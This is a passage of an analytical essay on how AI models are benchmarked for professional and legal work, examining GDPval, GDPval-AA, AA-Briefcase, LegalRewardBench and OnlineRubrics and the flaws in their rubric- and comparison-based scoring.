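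With a win rate of 39%, that comes to about 360 minutes, so using GPT-5 makes the work only 1.12 times as fast. If the professional redid only the unfit 18%, the expected time would be about 186 minutes, and the work would be more than twice as fast. A law firm's time would probably fall between these estimates, because the firm would want to improve some of the subpar memos before sending them. Neither estimate accounts for catastrophic mistakes that the reviewer misses.

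### The same tasks without the professional

OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 article in EconoTimes. Artificial Analysis does keep a current ranking on the 220 public tasks, called GDPval-AA, but it measures something different. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the procedure:

| | GDPval | GDPval-AA |
|---|---|---|
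| Opponent | A professional | Another model |
| Judge | Professionals in the occupation | One of three LLMs, which take turns |
| Score | Percentage of wins and ties | Rating, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fixed at 1,600 |
| Human standard | Yes | No |

In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first with a rating of 1,866 ± 26, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. The leader's interval overlaps those of the next five entries. LLM judges make it affordable to test many models, but readers can't tell from the ratings how often a professional would prefer the leader's work to a colleague's.

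The ratings come from a variant of the Bradley–Terry model called Crowd-BT, which allows for judges who sometimes pick the wrong winner. If q is the chance that a judge votes for the true winner, then:

P(judge votes for A) = q × P(A wins) + (1 − q) × P(B wins)

The leader's 266-point advantage over DeepSeek V4.1 Flash corresponds to winning 82% of matches. If q were 0.9, for example, the judges would vote for the leader only 76% of the time, and the ordinary formula would give a gap of about 198 points. Crowd-BT corrects for random mistakes this way, but it can't correct for a preference that all three judges share, such as one for long reports.

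Models can rank differently on different kinds of benchmark. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol on the previous version of GDPval-AA. On GDP.pdf, where an answer passes only if it meets every criterion, Astra passed on 31% of attempts and Sol on 27%. The grading method may not be the reason, because the tasks also differ. Astra also took fewer turns per GDPval task than Sol, 24 compared with 45.

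### AA-Briefcase: one rating from three kinds of check

Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 91 private tasks in fields such as data science and corporate strategy. Its designers wanted to catch work that looks polished but is wrong, which rubric checks can do, and still reward depth and presentation, which they leave to comparisons. The parts come together in four steps:

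1. LLM judges mark each rubric criterion as passed or failed.
2. A program turns these results into synthetic matches. When two models have done the same task, the one that did better on the rubric wins.
3. LLM judges compare pairs of submissions for analytical quality, and separately for presentation.
4. A Crowd-BT fit produces the combined rating.

Benton and Gallacher turned exam marks into wins in the same way, but only to compare two grading methods. This benchmark uses the conversion as part of its headline score.

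A synthetic match records which model won but not by how much. Suppose model A meets 62% of the criteria on nine tasks and 10% on a tenth, while model B meets 60% on the same nine and 90% on the tenth. B has the higher average (63% against 57%), but A wins nine of the ten matches and gets a much higher rubric rating.

Like an Arena rating, the combined rating does not show how good the work is in absolute terms. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model scored above 50% at launch.

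Finally, merging the parts lets presentation make up for errors. In this invented example, each part has the same number of matches and equally reliable judges:

| Part | Matches won by A | A's lead in rating points |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric | 70% | 147 |
| Analytical quality | 50% | 0 |
| Presentation | 30% | −147 |
| Combined | 50% | 0 |

Most law firms would prefer model A because it is right more often, but the models have the same combined rating, so the separate results are more useful to firms. When the benchmark launched, Claude Fable 5 led on the rubric and on analytical quality, while Claude Opus 4.8 shared the lead on presentation.

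In early December, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 first with 1,811 points and Claude Opus 5.5 second with 1,796, each with a margin of error of about 10 points. These margins reflect chance variation in the matches but not faults in the rubrics. For example, the rubric judges don't see the source files and are told to check only that a citation is present, specific and well formed, so an invented citation could pass.

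For its overall Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides the result by 2,000. A rating of 1,811 becomes 0.66, which could be mistaken for the share of criteria that a model met.

### LegalRewardBench: keeping only the agreements

Developers often train models with a reward model, which scores answers in place of a person. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built *LEGALREWARDBENCH* to test whether such models can pick the better of two answers to a Chinese legal task. (This is a different group from the one that tested how few votes could change a ranking.) They produced the correct choices in four steps:

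1. Annotators with legal training write a rubric for each task, based partly on a reference answer.
2. A program or an LLM scores about 30 models' answers.
3. The researchers form pairs in which one answer scores at least 10% higher than the other and ranks in the top half.
4. An annotator judges each pair against the rubric, and the researchers keep it only if the annotator prefers the higher-scoring answer.

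This left 1,331 pairs. In a blind check of 5% of them, agreement was around 80%, both between annotators and between annotators and the automatic scores. The labels are probably cleaner than a single lawyer's votes would be, and each has a rubric that explains it.

But the procedure removes the pairs on which the two methods disagree. Suppose lawyers compared whole answers in 1,000 pairs. They might side with the rubric on 80% of the 400 pairs with a large score gap but only 55% of the other 600, which is 65% overall. The benchmark would keep only the 320 pairs that had a large gap and on which the lawyers agreed with the rubric. A reward model that copied the rubric's ranking would score 100% on those pairs.

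Step 4 also makes agreement more likely because the annotators can see the rubric. In JudgmentBench's comparisons, lawyers could prefer a memo for a quality that no criterion mentioned, but here an annotator who follows the instructions has much less freedom to do that.

The best model tested, Claude Opus 4.7, chose correctly 86.9% of the time, or 91.8% when it also saw the reference answer. Huang and colleagues conclude that reward models should use reference answers whenever possible. Some of the gain may occur because the labels came from rubrics based on those same answers.

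Length could also help a model pick the preferred answer, because preferred answers are a third longer on average. Only 124 of the pairs concern writing legal documents, the part of the benchmark closest to a memo, and Opus 4.7 got 82.7% of those right.

These pairs are good for checking whether a reward model recognises clear differences. To test the rubrics as well, the researchers could publish the pairs they discarded in step 4 and have lawyers compare them again without a rubric.

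### Finding new criteria by comparing answers

Comparisons can also show what a rubric is missing. In Harvey's preference studies, experts often chose between two thorough answers on the basis of hallucinations. Artificial Analysis, working with Harvey, then changed its version of Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark so that any material hallucination brings a task's score to zero, even if the work meets every criterion. The check covers invented content and contradictions of the case documents, such as a misquote of the police report. It doesn't cover legal correctness, so it would miss a misstatement of *Glik*.

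OnlineRubrics automates the search for missing criteria while a model trains on rubric rewards. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) repeat these steps throughout training:

1. The model in training and an earlier version of it each write eight answers to a request.
2. Another LLM, o3-mini, compares them in pairs and turns differences that the rubric doesn't cover into new criteria with weights.
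3. It removes duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
4. GPT-4.1-mini grades the answers on the old and new criteria together, and the result becomes the reward.

The team trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,500 general requests with human-written rubrics. As a control, they also had o3-mini write new criteria after seeing only one answer at a time. The first results column below uses only human-written criteria on new requests, and the others show win rates in percent:

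| Training | Rubric score | Same requests, LLM judge | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4 | 39.0 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| Human-written rubrics | 61.0 | 62.2 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| With criteria from single answers | 62.9 | 64.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
| With criteria from pairs | 63.2 | 68.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

Comparing answers barely improved the rubric score over looking at one answer at a time, but it raised all the win rates. One would expect this if comparisons reveal qualities that affect preferences but that rubric writers leave out.

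Most of the improvement on AlpacaEval seems to come from longer answers, though the correction for length may also remove some credit for useful content. Training with criteria drawn from pairs of answers raised the win rate by 25 points, but by only 2.2 points after the correction. Training with human-written rubrics alone raised it by 16.4 points before the correction and lowered it by 0.2 points after.

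The team also trained the model on 1,864 expert requests in science and mathematics. Criteria from pairs of answers raised the rubric score from 39.2 to 41.5, while criteria from single answers raised it to 40.9. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, accuracy rose from 36.2% to 38.1%, a gain of about four correct answers that could easily be luck.

Comparing answers shows how they differ, but someone still has to decide which differences are merits. Rezaei and colleagues unintentionally illustrate this with a hypothetical example. A user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives credit for saying that limewater turns milky. One answer adds that this reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, which they present as a strength the rubric misses. But sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so a criterion based on this difference would reward a mistake.

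For legal memos, lawyers could do this step themselves. They would compare two memos, write down why they prefer one, and add a reason to the rubric only if another lawyer agreed it should count for any answer to the request. In the wiretapping case, they might notice that only one memo includes advice to back up the video. Once that advice was in the rubric, graders would credit it in every later memo.
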